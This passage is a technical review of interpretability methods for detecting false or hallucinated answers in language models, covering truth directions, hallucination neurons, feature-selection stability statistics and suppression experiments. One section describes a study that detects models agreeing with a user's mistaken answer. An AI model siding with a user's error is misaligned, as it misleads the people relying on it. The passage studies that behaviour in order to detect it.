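To predict wrong answers, Ferrando and colleagues used the chat version of Gemma 2B, excluded all refusals, and read the features just before the model began its answer. The best feature reached an AUROC of 0.73 on films, cities and songs, but not players, because the model refused nearly all the questions about them. This is a good result for a single feature read before the answer, and the method doesn't require anyone to mark the answer tokens.

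### A truth direction under pressure from the user

Shiromani, Chaudhury and Kunda (2026), in *The Hypocrisy Gap*, combine many autoencoder features into one direction and use it to detect answers in which a model goes along with a user's mistake. They first give the model neutral prompts that contain a question and a proposed answer, and ask whether the claim is factually correct. They then fit an L1-penalised regression on the autoencoder features at the last token to separate right answers from wrong ones. The regression's weights, scaled to length 1, are the truth direction.

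They then put the model under pressure. A user states a wrong answer, and the model has to explain in a few sentences whether the user is correct and finish with a verdict. For each question, $T$ is the projection of the neutral prompt with the right answer onto the truth direction, and $F$ is the projection of the average activation over the explanation. After putting both on a standard scale, they compute

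$$H = T - F .$$

A large $H$ means that the activations looked true in the neutral setting and less so in the explanation.

The table gives the AUROC for detecting answers that side with the user, with intervals from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The baseline is the difference between the log-probabilities the model assigns to the two possible verdicts before it writes the explanation.

| Model | $H$ | Output probability |
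|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 0.73 (0.69–0.78) | 0.42 (0.37–0.47) |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.55 (0.49–0.61) | 0.45 (0.39–0.52) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 (0.52–0.65) | 0.50 (0.43–0.56) |

Only the Gemma result is clearly useful. The interval for Qwen includes 0.5, so $H$ may not detect anything in that model. Reversing the baseline's sign would raise its Qwen score from 0.45 to 0.55, the same as $H$, and would give it 0.58 in Gemma, still well below $H$'s 0.73.

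Shiromani and colleagues get similar results when they keep only questions where the probe labels the right answer true, which they describe as cases where the model "knows" the truth. But a probe that tends to label statements true would also label the user's wrong answer true, so this filter doesn't show that the probe rejects the wrong answer. Shiromani and colleagues also warn that a direction learned from one template may reflect that template more than factual correctness.

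### Autoencoder features against dense probes

Neither autoencoder study's main results include a dense probe on the same activations, so it isn't clear whether the autoencoder helped. The best evidence comes from Kantamneni and colleagues, who found that dense probes did better on average across 113 classification tasks. Those tasks cover far more than truth, and Kantamneni and colleagues don't rule out that autoencoders are useful for other purposes, but they conclude that anyone who proposes an interpretability method should test it on practical tasks against strong baselines.

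We should expect this result because an autoencoder computes its features from the activation vector, so the features can't contain information that the vector lacks. They can only make some of the vector's information easier to use with few weights. A dense probe on the vector can also use whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, which is missing from the features. The case for using a short list of autoencoder features therefore depends on what a person can learn from it.

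### Which figures can be compared

None of these studies tested neurons, heads and autoencoder features on the same answers from the same model. Gao and colleagues report accuracy and the others report AUROC, and even if these were converted to one scale, the studies would still differ in the text they tested. The highest figures come from short statements not written by the model. With the same method, Guo and colleagues score about 0.22 lower on a model's own answers. Gao and colleagues use the answer after the model has written it, while Guo and colleagues and Ferrando and colleagues use the prompt before the model answers, which is a harder task. Each result in the table below can therefore fairly be compared only with the baseline in its own row.

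| Study | Selected features | Test | Result | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | MLP neurons with nonzero L1 weights | Own answers, TriviaQA, six models | Accuracy 70.1–83.6% | Random neurons, 56.1–68.4% |
| Gao and colleagues | The same neurons | Own answers, BioASQ, six models | Accuracy 66.0–75.5% | Random neurons, 52.8–66.9% |
| Guo and colleagues | Best head in each layer | Azaria and Mitchell's statements, three models | AUROC 0.954–0.975 | Random head in each layer, 0.947–0.972 |
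| Guo and colleagues | Best head in each layer | Own answers, TruthfulQA, six models | AUROC 0.71–0.81 | Earlier head probe, 0.63–0.75 |
| Ferrando and colleagues | One autoencoder feature, by t-statistic | Own answers on films, cities and songs, one model | AUROC 0.73 | Guessing, 0.5 |
| Shiromani and colleagues | Autoencoder features with nonzero L1 weights | Agreement with a mistaken user, three models | AUROC 0.55–0.73 | Output probability, 0.42–0.50 |

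## Whether the same features rank first in a second run

A list of top-ranked features can detect errors accurately and still change when a researcher repeats the selection. Cavus and colleagues repeated the search for hallucination neurons by Gao and colleagues in Gemma 3 4B. The neurons they found predicted wrong answers well on two of three sets of questions. But when they redrew the training examples from the same pool, any two of the resulting lists shared only about 60% to 80% of their neurons.

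The list of top-ranked neurons changes between runs for two reasons. With hundreds of thousands of candidates, some neurons get onto the list by chance. Many neurons also carry nearly the same information, so a selection method can swap one for another with little effect on accuracy. Statistical corrections remove most of the chance selections, but they provide no basis for choosing between two equivalent neurons.

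### Chance among 348,160 neurons

At the usual 5% significance level, a neuron that has nothing to do with truth has a one in twenty chance of passing a test for whether it responds to truth. Of Gemma 3 4B's 348,160 neurons, about 17,400 would pass on average even if none responded to truth. Correlation between neurons doesn't change this average, but correlated neurons tend to pass or fail together, so the number that pass varies more from run to run.

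A Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. Each neuron then needs a p-value below about 0.00000014, and the chance that even one irrelevant neuron passes is at most 5%. The AUROC needed to pass depends on the amount of data. With 50 true and 50 false statements, a neuron needs at least about 0.81, or at most 0.19 if it is more active on false statements. With 1,000 of each, 0.57 is enough. An AUROC of 0.57 is little use in a detector, so in their search for neurons that recognise AI-written text, Blicharz and Grunwald require an AUROC above 0.7 or below 0.3 as well as a pass on the corrected test.

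The same correction works for confidence intervals. If a researcher scans many components and reports the best one, the uncorrected interval will be too narrow. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) recommends printing the corrected interval beside the uncorrected estimate.

Another solution is to hold back half the statements. The researcher ranks the neurons on one half and tests only the top 20 on the other, where an average of one would pass by chance. A Bonferroni correction for 20 tests requires a p-value of only 0.0025. However, splitting the statements leaves only half the data for the ranking. The researcher also has to shorten the list before the second test, because if it included all 17,400 neurons that passed the first test by chance, about 870 would pass again.

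Both methods aim to keep nearly all irrelevant neurons out. Control of the *false discovery rate* instead limits the share of irrelevant neurons among those selected. Suppose 700 neurons have p-values below 0.0001. Chance would produce about 35 of these, which is 5% of 700, so a researcher who accepts 5% can keep them all. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this calculation at every possible cut-off. *Incoherent Values?* (2026), which applies it to tests of language models' preferences, sorts the $M$ p-values from smallest to largest and gives the $i$-th an adjusted value of

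$$q_{(i)} = \min_{j \ge i} \frac{M\,p_{(j)}}{j}.$$

The researcher keeps every feature whose adjusted value is below the chosen rate. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) points out that this procedure is much less conservative than Bonferroni and suits exploratory work, such as listing candidate neurons.

These corrections deal only with chance, so a neuron that responds to sentence length can still pass them if the true and false statements differ in length. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends running the same analysis on a network with random weights, as Bao and colleagues did with Llama 3.1 8B. The title refers to a 2009 study in which uncorrected statistics found brain activity in a dead fish. The paper's example uses 300 sentences from film reviews and a randomly initialised BERT. Uncorrected tests found activations that correlated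 with whether a review was positive, and a simple probe did better than chance. A correction would probably remove the correlations. The probe's success is harder to attribute to chance, because even random weights preserve some information about the words in a sentence.

### Why L1 selection swaps one neuron for another

Suppose two neurons always have the same standardised activation. A regression's prediction then depends on their weights only through the sum, $w_1 + w_2$. If the best sum is 1, the L1 penalty $|w_1| + |w_2|$ is 1 whether one neuron has all the weight or they share it equally, so the penalty doesn't determine which neuron gets the weight. The L2 penalty, $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, is 1 if one neuron has all the weight but only 0.5 if they share it equally, so L2 regression divides the weight between them.

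Real neurons are rarely exact copies of each other, so which one L1 selects depends on chance variation in the training data. Faletto and Bien (2022) prove this for a simple case in *Cluster Stability Selection*. An outcome depends strongly on a hidden quantity and weakly on a visible one, and the researcher has two equally good noisy measurements of the hidden quantity. As the researcher relaxes the penalty, the regression tends to select one of the two measurements at random, then the weaker variable, and the other measurement only much later. In a language model, the hidden quantity might be the model's uncertainty about an answer, and the two measurements might be neurons that respond to it.

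Equivalent neurons can make the list change between runs without changing the detector's accuracy. Suppose ten pairs of equivalent neurons carry the whole signal, and each run selects one neuron from each pair at random. Two runs will share five neurons on average. With five shared, they select 15 different neurons in total, so their Jaccard overlap is 5/15, or 0.33, even though both detectors work equally well. More data won't make the lists agree if the neurons are equivalent. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this problem non-identifiability (several explanations fit the observations equally well) and distinguishes it from estimation error, which larger samples reduce.

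Scoring each feature separately avoids the arbitrary choice between copies, because copies get nearly the same score and rank close together. However, a cut-off after the top ten can still fall between them. The scores are also noisy. For a neuron with a true AUROC of 0.70, an estimate from 100 true and 100 false statements has a standard error of about 0.037, so a neuron with a true AUROC of 0.72 will often rank below it.

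### Five checks on the hallucination neurons

Cavus and colleagues tested Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model, on 2,000 examples from each of three question sets. They fitted an L1-penalised regression to the neurons' CETT values, as Gao and colleagues had done, and then applied five checks:

- *Correlation.* For each selected neuron, they found the unselected neuron that correlates with it most strongly.
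- *Resampling.* They repeated the selection on five bootstrap samples, which draw examples at random from the training set and allow repeats, and measured the Jaccard overlap between the resulting lists.
- *Change of penalty.* They refitted the regression with an L2 penalty and counted how many of the L1 neurons were among the same number of top-ranked L2 neurons.
- *Control neurons.* They suppressed the selected neurons and compared the effect with that of random neurons from the same layers.
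- *Other data and models.* They compared the neurons selected on different question sets and in the two models.

| | TriviaQA | BioASQ | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, Gemma 3 4B | 0.811 | 0.974 | 0.628 |
| AUROC, MedGemma 4B | 0.735 | 0.955 | 0.612 |
| Gemma neurons checked | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Correlation above 0.7 with an unselected neuron | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Average Jaccard overlap between resamples | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
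| L1 neurons that also rank at the top under L2 | 10% | 25% | 0% |

Detection is good on TriviaQA, excellent on BioASQ and weak on Natural Questions. Some of the success may be due to refusals, which count as wrong answers here and are easy to recognise.

19 of the 22 neurons correlate strongly with at least one neuron off the list. Searching so many neurons can't explain this, since the largest chance correlation over 2,000 examples would be only about 0.1. But two neurons with a correlation of 0.7 share only about half their variance, so not every correlated neuron is a full substitute for the one on the list. Some of the correlation may also come from the CETT measure, because all the values in a layer rise together when the layer's output vector gets shorter.

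If two resamples give lists of equal length, the Jaccard overlaps mean that they share about 6.4 of 10 neurons on TriviaQA, 6.5 of 8 on BioASQ and 2.5 of 4 on Natural Questions. Lists from entirely new questions would probably overlap less, because each bootstrap sample contains about 63% of the original examples and any two samples share many of them. When Cavus and colleagues repeated the whole TriviaQA run, they got ten neurons instead of nine and an AUROC of 0.820 instead of 0.811. The paper doesn't report how many neurons these two runs share, but its other comparisons imply at least two.

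Only three of the 22 neurons rank equally high under an L2 penalty. L2 regression spreads weight across a group of correlated neurons, so a neuron with many near copies gets a small weight even if the group matters a lot. The low agreement is therefore further evidence of redundancy and doesn't show that either ranking is wrong.

No neuron appears on all three of Gemma's lists. The TriviaQA and BioASQ lists share four neurons, TriviaQA and Natural Questions share one, and BioASQ and Natural Questions share none. Cavus and colleagues report that four shared neurons is far more than two random draws from 348,160 would produce. But random draws are a weak baseline, because an L1 regression may tend to select certain neurons, such as those whose values vary most, whatever it is trained to predict. Comparing the lists with neurons selected for an unrelated label would be a stricter test.

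Although the lists overlap little, each one detects wrong answers on the other question sets. The table gives the AUROC in Gemma. The BioASQ and Natural Questions detectors come from separate runs, so their scores on their own questions differ from the scores above.

| Neurons selected on | Tested on TriviaQA | Tested on BioASQ | Tested on Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.811 | 0.868 | 0.721 |
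| BioASQ | 0.626 | 0.969 | 0.646 |
| Natural Questions | 0.684 | 0.809 | 0.702 |

The neurons selected on Natural Questions have an AUROC of 0.809 on BioASQ, although none of them were also selected on BioASQ. The TriviaQA neurons do slightly better on Natural Questions than the neurons selected on Natural Questions itself. The thresholds transfer much less well. With its original threshold, the BioASQ detector has a balanced accuracy of 0.502 on TriviaQA and 0.500 on Natural Questions, which is no better than guessing. A user would need some labelled answers from the new subject to set a new threshold.

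The suppression test is the least convincing part of the study. Suppressing nine neurons lowered Gemma's accuracy on TriviaQA by 2.4 percentage points, from 49.6% to 47.2%. Cavus and colleagues write that random neurons don't reproduce this effect. Their table lists a "random baseline" of 0.482 without defining it, but it appears to be the accuracy after suppressing random neurons from the same layers. If so, suppressing random neurons lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. In MedGemma on BioASQ, suppressing the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, while the random value is 1.8 points above the untouched model's. The reported significance tests compare the suppressed model with the untouched one, so they don't show that the selected neurons matter more than random ones. The drop in accuracy is also odd, because suppressing neurons that cause wrong answers should raise accuracy.

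### Keeping the neurons that many resamples select

In *Stability Selection*, Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008) choose features by resampling. They draw half the data at random, run the selection, and repeat this many times, keeping only the features selected in a large share of the runs. In one test, they took the activity of 4,088 genes in 115 samples of bacteria and shuffled the values of all but six genes, so that the rest could predict nothing. Three of the six genes stood out from the shuffled ones with ordinary L1 selection, compared with at least four with stability selection.

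The method also limits the expected number of irrelevant features, $V$. If each run selects $q$ of $p$ features on average, and a feature has to appear in a share $\pi$ of the runs, then

$$\mathbb{E}[V] \le \frac{q^2}{(2\pi - 1)\,p} .$$

For Gemma's 348,160 neurons and a 60% threshold, the upper bound on the expected number of irrelevant neurons that pass the threshold is below 1 if each run selects fewer than about 264 neurons. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) explains that the bound assumes every irrelevant feature is equally likely to be selected. This is unlikely to hold for neurons, because some vary far more than others.

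Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, used stability selection to find neurons that predict citation errors. They had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct write references from memory and checked each title, author list, year, venue and DOI (a publication's permanent identifier). For each field, they ran a separate *elastic net* regression, which combines an L1 penalty with a small L2 penalty, on 20 random halves of the data. They kept neurons that appeared in more than 60% of the runs and had positive weights. Out of 1,769,472 neurons, this left 224 for titles, 129 for years, 78 for authors, 51 for venues and 30 for DOIs.

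When Chen and colleagues shuffled the labels and repeated the procedure, no neuron passed. This is better evidence than the error bound that the original selections weren't due to chance. They describe the bound as well below one, but that requires fewer than about 595 neurons per run, and they don't report the average number per run. They also used only 20 runs, while the usual recommendation is 100. A neuron that half of all possible runs would select has a 13% chance of appearing in more than 60% of 20 runs, but only about a 2% chance of appearing in more than 60% of 100 runs.

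Suppressing the title neurons raised title accuracy from 76.3% to 82.8%, and suppressing the author neurons raised author-list accuracy from 17.5% to 23.7%. Suppressing the venue neurons lowered venue accuracy from 41.2% to 35.1%. Each figure comes from about 100 references, so a change of six points is about six references. Suppressing random neurons lowered accuracy in every field, but the difference between selected and random neurons was not statistically significant (p = 0.062).

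Stability selection can also discard the best features. If two neurons are equally good and L1 picks one each time, both appear in about half the runs and neither reaches 60%. *Stability Selection via Variable Decorrelation* (2025) restates Faletto and Bien's result for large samples: the two strong variables each appear in half the runs, while a weaker variable with no copy appears in all of them. Faletto and Bien put correlated features into groups and count the runs that select at least one member. The detector then uses a weighted average of each important group.

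The elastic net also reduces the problem, because its L2 part encourages the regression to select correlated variables together, as *Sparse Learning for Variable Selection with Structures and Nonlinearities* (2019) explains. Chen and colleagues gave L2 only a fifth of the total penalty and didn't test whether that was enough to keep correlated neurons together.

*A Stable Lasso* (2025) distinguishes methods that retain every informative member of a group of correlated features from methods that retain only some. Which is better depends on the purpose. A detector needs only one good member, or an average of several, but a researcher who wants to know which neurons carry the signal should list them all.

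### Comparing each feature with a knockoff

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* applies a different test to autoencoder features. For each feature, the method generates a *knockoff*, an artificial variable that has the same correlations with the other features but no information about the label beyond what the real features contain. An L1-penalised regression then uses the features and their knockoffs together. The statistic for feature $j$ is

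$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j| ,$$

where $\beta_j$ is the weight of the feature and $\tilde\beta_j$ that of its knockoff. For an irrelevant feature, $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features below $-t$ therefore estimates how many irrelevant ones are above $t$. The method chooses the smallest $t$ for which

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le 0.1 ,$$

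if the researcher accepts a false discovery rate of 10%.

The experiment used Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and 4,096 film-review sentences labeled as positive or negative in sentiment. The test kept 129 of 512 features, and about 13 of those 129 may be irrelevant. Nobody appears to have used the method on true and false statements yet.

The paper concludes that the other 75% of the features carry no relevant signal. This doesn't follow, because a feature can also fail the test for lack of data or because it has a near copy. The test measures whether a feature adds information beyond all the others, and neither of two near copies adds much beyond the other. Knockoffs therefore limit chance selections but don't solve the problem of interchangeable features.

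The guarantee also depends on realistic knockoffs. The experiment draws them from a bell-shaped distribution, although most autoencoder features are zero most of the time. Estimating the correlations requires more examples than features, so the analysis covers only the 512 most active of 32,768 features. This would have excluded a rare feature that responds to falsehood. The knockoffs are also random, so a second draw could change which features are selected, but the paper reports results for only one random seed.

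### Autoencoders that learn different features

A neuron or an attention head is part of the language model, so two researchers can check whether they selected the same one. Autoencoder features depend on a second network, and training that network again can produce different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. The runs shared only 30% of their features.

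In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. They counted a feature as reappearing in another autoencoder if that autoencoder had a feature pointing in nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other autoencoders. The model, the size of the autoencoder and the matching rule all differ from Paulo and Belrose's, so the two percentages aren't comparable.

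The average combines many features that reappeared in nearly every run with a smaller group that reappeared in almost none, and few features fell in between. The unstable features were active less often and mattered less for reconstructing the model's activations. Automatic descriptions mentioned substrings 38.9% of the time for unstable features, compared with 11.3% for stable ones. A supposed truth feature that seems to respond to part of a word is therefore worth checking for in another autoencoder. The individual unstable features changed between runs, but together they covered much the same part of the activation space each time. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that each autoencoder divides this shared region differently.

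The amount of training data also matters. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B with a reference autoencoder trained on 500 million tokens. The table shows the share of features with a close match in the reference, for two types of autoencoder.

| Training tokens | ReLU | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28% | 2% |
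| 25 million | 41% | 17% |
| 50 million | 47% | 29% |

The smaller autoencoders were nevertheless about as good as the reference at reconstruction and, even with 5 million tokens, at recognising a concept from a single feature. So two autoencoders can recognise a concept about equally well using different features. Two of the three example pairs in the paper have the same index in both autoencoders, which suggests that the runs began from the same random weights. Fully independent runs would probably agree less.

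### Detecting falsehood without locating truth

A detector can be reliable even if a second run ranks different features first. Once the researcher has fixed the features, weights and threshold, the detector's accuracy on new statements doesn't depend on whether other features would have worked as well. Overlap between the lists doesn't measure accuracy, so accuracy has to be tested separately. A single run can also give a misleading estimate of accuracy. Cavus and colleagues got an AUROC on Natural Questions of 0.628 in one run and 0.702 in another.

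Instability is a much bigger problem for the claim that a model represents truth, or produces hallucinations, in the particular neurons on a list, because it implies that other neurons couldn't take their place. Blicharz and Grunwald replace each unselected neuron's activation with its average, which shows whether the selected neurons are *sufficient* for detection. To test whether they are *necessary*, a researcher could remove them and the neurons correlated with them, then repeat the selection on the rest. If a new list worked just as well, the original would be only a sample of the neurons that carry the signal.

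Cavus and colleagues similarly suggest that the method finds part of a larger correlated structure, and that each neuron it finds may represent a group. They also single out neuron 4146 in layer 16 as a candidate for further experiments. This neuron appears on Gemma's TriviaQA and BioASQ lists and on MedGemma's BioASQ list.

A neuron that appears on every list may not respond to truth, and a stable ranking doesn't show that a feature affects the model's answers. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) notes that controlling selection errors doesn't test for this effect, so testing it requires an experiment that changes the feature and measures the result.

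## Whether the top-ranked features affect what the model says

A feature can correlate with falsehood without influencing the model's answer. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo and colleagues give a minimal example that also works for neurons. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation, high on true statements and low on false ones, but the answer depends only on the second. They have the same truth score, and a detector can use either, but only suppressing the second changes the answer. Collecting more statements won't reveal this difference, because the two activations are always equal.

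The first neuron is good enough for a detector, but not for showing that the model relies on it to answer truthfully, or for changing the answers by scaling neurons, as Gao and colleagues did with their hallucination neurons. Even for a detector, the second neuron may be safer. Further training could alter the first neuron without making the model's answers worse, so training wouldn't tend to preserve the neuron's link with truth.

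### How Li and colleagues choose truth neurons

In *Truth Neurons*, Li and colleagues rank neurons by their estimated effect on the answer instead of by their activation. For each TruthfulQA question, they show the model a right and a wrong answer, labeled A and B in random order, and instruct it to reply with the letter. They use this two-option version because a decision tree that ignores the questions could in theory score 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version. Let $f_t$ be the probability that the model gives the right letter, in upper or lower case, and $f_f$ the probability that it gives the wrong one.

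A simple estimate of a neuron's effect is the slope of $f_t$ with respect to the neuron's activation, multiplied by the activation. This estimate is too low when the probability has levelled off. Suppose $f_t = 1/(1+e^{-2n})$, where $n$ is the activation, and $n = 2$ on some prompt. Then $f_t$ is 0.98, compared with 0.50 at $n = 0$, so the neuron adds 0.48. But the slope at $n = 2$ is 0.035, so the estimate is only 0.07.

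*Integrated gradients* solves this by measuring the slope at many points on the way:

1. Record the neuron's activation on the prompt, $n$, and on a baseline input, $n'$.
2. Move the activation from $n'$ to $n$ in $m$ equal steps, and compute the slope of $f_t$ after each one.
3. Average the slopes and multiply by $n - n'$.

As a formula,

$$\mathrm{Attr}_t = \frac{n-n'}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial f_t}{\partial n}\Big(n' + \tfrac{k}{m}(n-n')\Big).$$

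In the example, the 20 steps that Li and colleagues use give an estimate of 0.46, close to the true value of 0.48. The paper doesn't state its baseline input, although the result depends on it.

Li and colleagues repeat the calculation for the wrong letter and subtract:

$$D = \mathrm{Attr}_t - \mathrm{Attr}_f .$$

A neuron that raises the right letter's probability by 0.2 and lowers the wrong letter's by 0.1 has a $D$ of 0.3, while one that raises both by 0.2 has a $D$ of zero. The subtraction is meant to remove neurons that make the model more likely to reply with a letter without affecting which letter it chooses.

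$D$ doesn't always exclude neurons that raise the probability of both letters. Suppose a neuron doubles both probabilities at the expense of other replies. If the right letter goes from 0.3 to 0.6 and the wrong one from 0.1 to 0.2, $D$ is 0.2. It is positive only because the model already favoured the right answer, and Li and colleagues keep only questions on which it does. Computing $D$ on questions the model gets wrong would reveal such a neuron, because its $D$ would be negative there.

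For each question, Li and colleagues keep the neurons whose $D$ is at least $t$% of the largest value, treating MLP and attention neurons separately. They then keep only the neurons that meet this threshold for at least 40% of the questions. Finally, they use a t-test with a Bonferroni correction to check that each neuron's average $D$ is above zero.

One half of the questions is used to select the neurons and the other half for the t-test, so that the test isn't circular.

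### What happened when they suppressed the neurons

Li and colleagues set the selected neurons' activations to zero and tested six models on all three sets of questions in the table. On TruthfulQA, they repeated the test ten times, with the answers in a new random order each time, and also suppressed the same number of randomly chosen neurons. All figures except the number of neurons are accuracies in per cent. Guessing gives 50% on TruthfulQA and on their two-option version of TriviaQA, and 25% on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions.

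| Model | Neurons | TruthfulQA, untouched | Random neurons suppressed | Truth neurons suppressed | TriviaQA, before and after | MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35 | 65.67 | 65.91 | 58.59 | 63.51, 62.90 | 62.10, 62.70 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 114 | 55.55 | 55.47 | 49.90 | 58.60, 55.16 | 51.87, 44.54 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 655 | 50.76 | 51.42 | 49.38 | 60.07, 59.46 | 50.81, 28.13 |
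| Llama-3.1-8B | 37 | 62.15 | 62.10 | 43.31 | 70.15, 62.41 | 61.29, 53.85 |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 181 | 58.06 | 58.46 | 50.04 | 63.39, 52.09 | 45.21, 44.73 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 75 | 61.89 | 61.85 | 49.35 | 59.09, 49.88 | 58.68, 55.73 |

Suppressing 37 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B lowers accuracy on TruthfulQA by almost 19 points, while suppressing 655 in OLMo-2-7B lowers it by 1.4. OLMo-2-7B's accuracy could hardly fall further, because it scores 50.76% without suppression, which is what guessing would give. Li and colleagues report a significant fall in all six models, but their test compares ten repetitions that use the same questions and neurons, so it rules out only the order of the answers as the cause. With 790 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.8 points from the choice of questions alone, so the result for OLMo-2-7B is no evidence of truth neurons.

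Li and colleagues conclude that the neurons encode truthfulness in general. They point out that suppressing them affected most categories of TruthfulQA questions about equally, but had less effect on questions that ask which celebrity fits a description. Most of the neurons are in the middle layers, with a smaller group in later ones, which agrees with earlier work on where models encode truth.

### Lost truthfulness or a damaged choice

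We would expect an accuracy of 50% if the model could no longer distinguish the right answer from the wrong one, or if it still could but no longer gave the matching letter. Either kind of damage would affect all categories of question about equally, so the similar effect across categories doesn't favour either explanation.

The selection method could easily pick neurons that only help produce the answer letter. For example, a neuron might be active only when the model is about to reply B. The model answers every question that Li and colleagues keep correctly, so this neuron is active exactly when B is the right answer. That happens on about half the questions, enough to pass the 40% filter. Suppressing the neuron would make the model reply A too often, and accuracy would fall towards 50% even if the model still distinguished the true answer from the false one internally.

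The results contain some evidence against this explanation. If a model always replied A or chose at random, its score would vary by about 1.8 points between repetitions, because the order of the answers changes each time. The reported spread for the suppressed models is only 0.7 to 1.3 points. If those figures are standard deviations, the models were still choosing partly by the content of the answers. The suppressed neurons are also concentrated in the middle layers, whereas neurons that produce a particular letter would probably be mostly in late layers.

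Llama-3.1-8B's score of 43.31% is harder to explain by guessing, because it is well below 50%. TruthfulQA's wrong answers are popular misconceptions, so a model that had lost whatever normally keeps it from choosing them might choose them more than half the time. This score is the paper's best evidence for an effect on truthfulness. Accuracy would also be about 43%, though, if 13% of the replies contained neither letter and the rest were guesses. Li and colleagues tried to preserve the model's ability to follow instructions, but they don't report how many replies were valid.

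OLMo-2-7B is the clearest case of probable damage. Its MMLU score falls from 50.81% to 28.13%, close to chance, while its TriviaQA score barely changes. Losing a general ability to tell true from false should have affected both scores. For TriviaQA, Li and colleagues compare the probabilities of the two options, so they get an answer even if the model would have replied with something else. For MMLU, they instruct the model to reply with a single letter. If they score the reply itself, a model that had stopped following this instruction would do badly on MMLU and still do well on TriviaQA.

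Suppressing random neurons changed accuracy on TruthfulQA by at most 0.7 points, so removing just any 37 neurons from Llama-3.1-8B doesn't do the same damage as removing the truth neurons. Removing 37 other important neurons still might. The random test doesn't rule this out, because a random neuron in a model with hundreds of thousands usually contributes very little to a given answer. Li and colleagues chose the truth neurons because they affect the probability of the right letter, so it would have been surprising if suppressing them had made no difference.

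A better control would apply the same selection method to two-option questions that have nothing to do with facts, such as which of two words is longer. If suppressing the neurons selected this way lowered TruthfulQA scores as much as suppressing the truth neurons did, the truth neurons would probably be neurons for choosing an option. A second test would suppress the truth neurons and measure whether the model can still choose the longer word. If they are real truth neurons, this ability shouldn't change. A third test would drop the option letters and compare the probabilities of the answers' own words.

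The choice of the threshold $t$ reintroduces some of the circularity that the split was meant to prevent. Li and colleagues started at 20% for each model and adjusted $t$ until suppression noticeably changed performance without stopping the model from following instructions. The final values range from 1% for Qwen2.5-3B to 25% for Llama-3.1-8B. Li and colleagues therefore chose each set of neurons partly for the effect that they then report, and measured that effect on the dataset they had used to find the neurons. They did not choose the random sets for their effect. The results on TriviaQA and MMLU are less affected by this problem, but the paper gives no figures for random neurons on either.

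There is good evidence that a few dozen neurons in Llama-3.1-8B strongly affect its answers to these questions, and weaker evidence that they do so because they carry information about truth.

### Ranking by activation and ranking by effect

Most rankings in this field use activations, which leaves open whether the top features also have the largest effects on what the model says. Guo and colleagues tested this in October 2026 on autoencoder features from GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. Their eleven tasks include naming a country's capital, giving antonyms and subtracting two-digit numbers. None of the tasks involves sorting true statements from false ones, so the study is only indirect evidence about truth scores.

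A top-ranked feature can affect the model's output less than a lower-ranked one. In one example, Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". An importance score computed from activations had selected 39 features for this task. Suppressing the first-ranked feature raised the probability to 0.353, while suppressing the 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though suppressing the first changed the model's activations four times as much. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results, by a rule that favoured such contrasts. On similar prompts about Lebanon and Italy, suppressing the 23rd feature raised the probability by only about 0.01.

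The general argument is that ordinary prompts show how the model responds to combinations of activations that occur naturally. An intervention can produce a combination that never occurs naturally, and two models that behave identically on every ordinary prompt could respond differently to that combination. No score based only on the observed activations and outputs can therefore determine the effect of such an intervention. This applies to a difference in means as much as to a trained probe.

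The model's gradients supply the missing information. If $H$ stands for the activations at all tokens after the first, $\Delta(H)$ for the change that the researcher makes and $F$ for the log-probability of the answer, the estimated effect is

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)^{\top}\,\nabla F(H)\big].$$

This takes one backward pass through the model per prompt. It uses only the slope at the actual activations, so it needs less compute than integrated gradients but can be wrong for large changes, as the simple estimate was in the example with $f_t$.

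Guo and colleagues compared this gradient estimate with the effect predicted by a linear probe. When they suppressed one feature at a time, the gradient estimate had the right sign in 91% to 97% of cases where the answer's probability changed, while the probe's prediction did in 17% to 35%. The probe seems to do worse than chance because Guo and colleagues count a prediction of no change as an error. The probe predicts no change whenever a feature is inactive at the final token, the only token it uses. In GPT-2 and the Gemma models, about a third of the selected features had a measurable effect on a task although the probe predicted almost no effect. Nearly all of these features were never active at the final token. A truth score computed only at the full stop would miss features that affect the output but are inactive there.

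They also tested which ranking puts the most influential feature first, pushing the activations along each feature's direction by different amounts. The table shows how many of the 28 combinations of model and task each ranking got right. Choosing at random would get about 3.3 right.

| Features ranked by | Push of one standard deviation | Push as large as the feature's highest observed activation | Five times that |
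|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated effect from gradients | 28 | 16 | 5 |
| Importance score from activations | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Size of the probe's weight | 2 | 1 | 3 |

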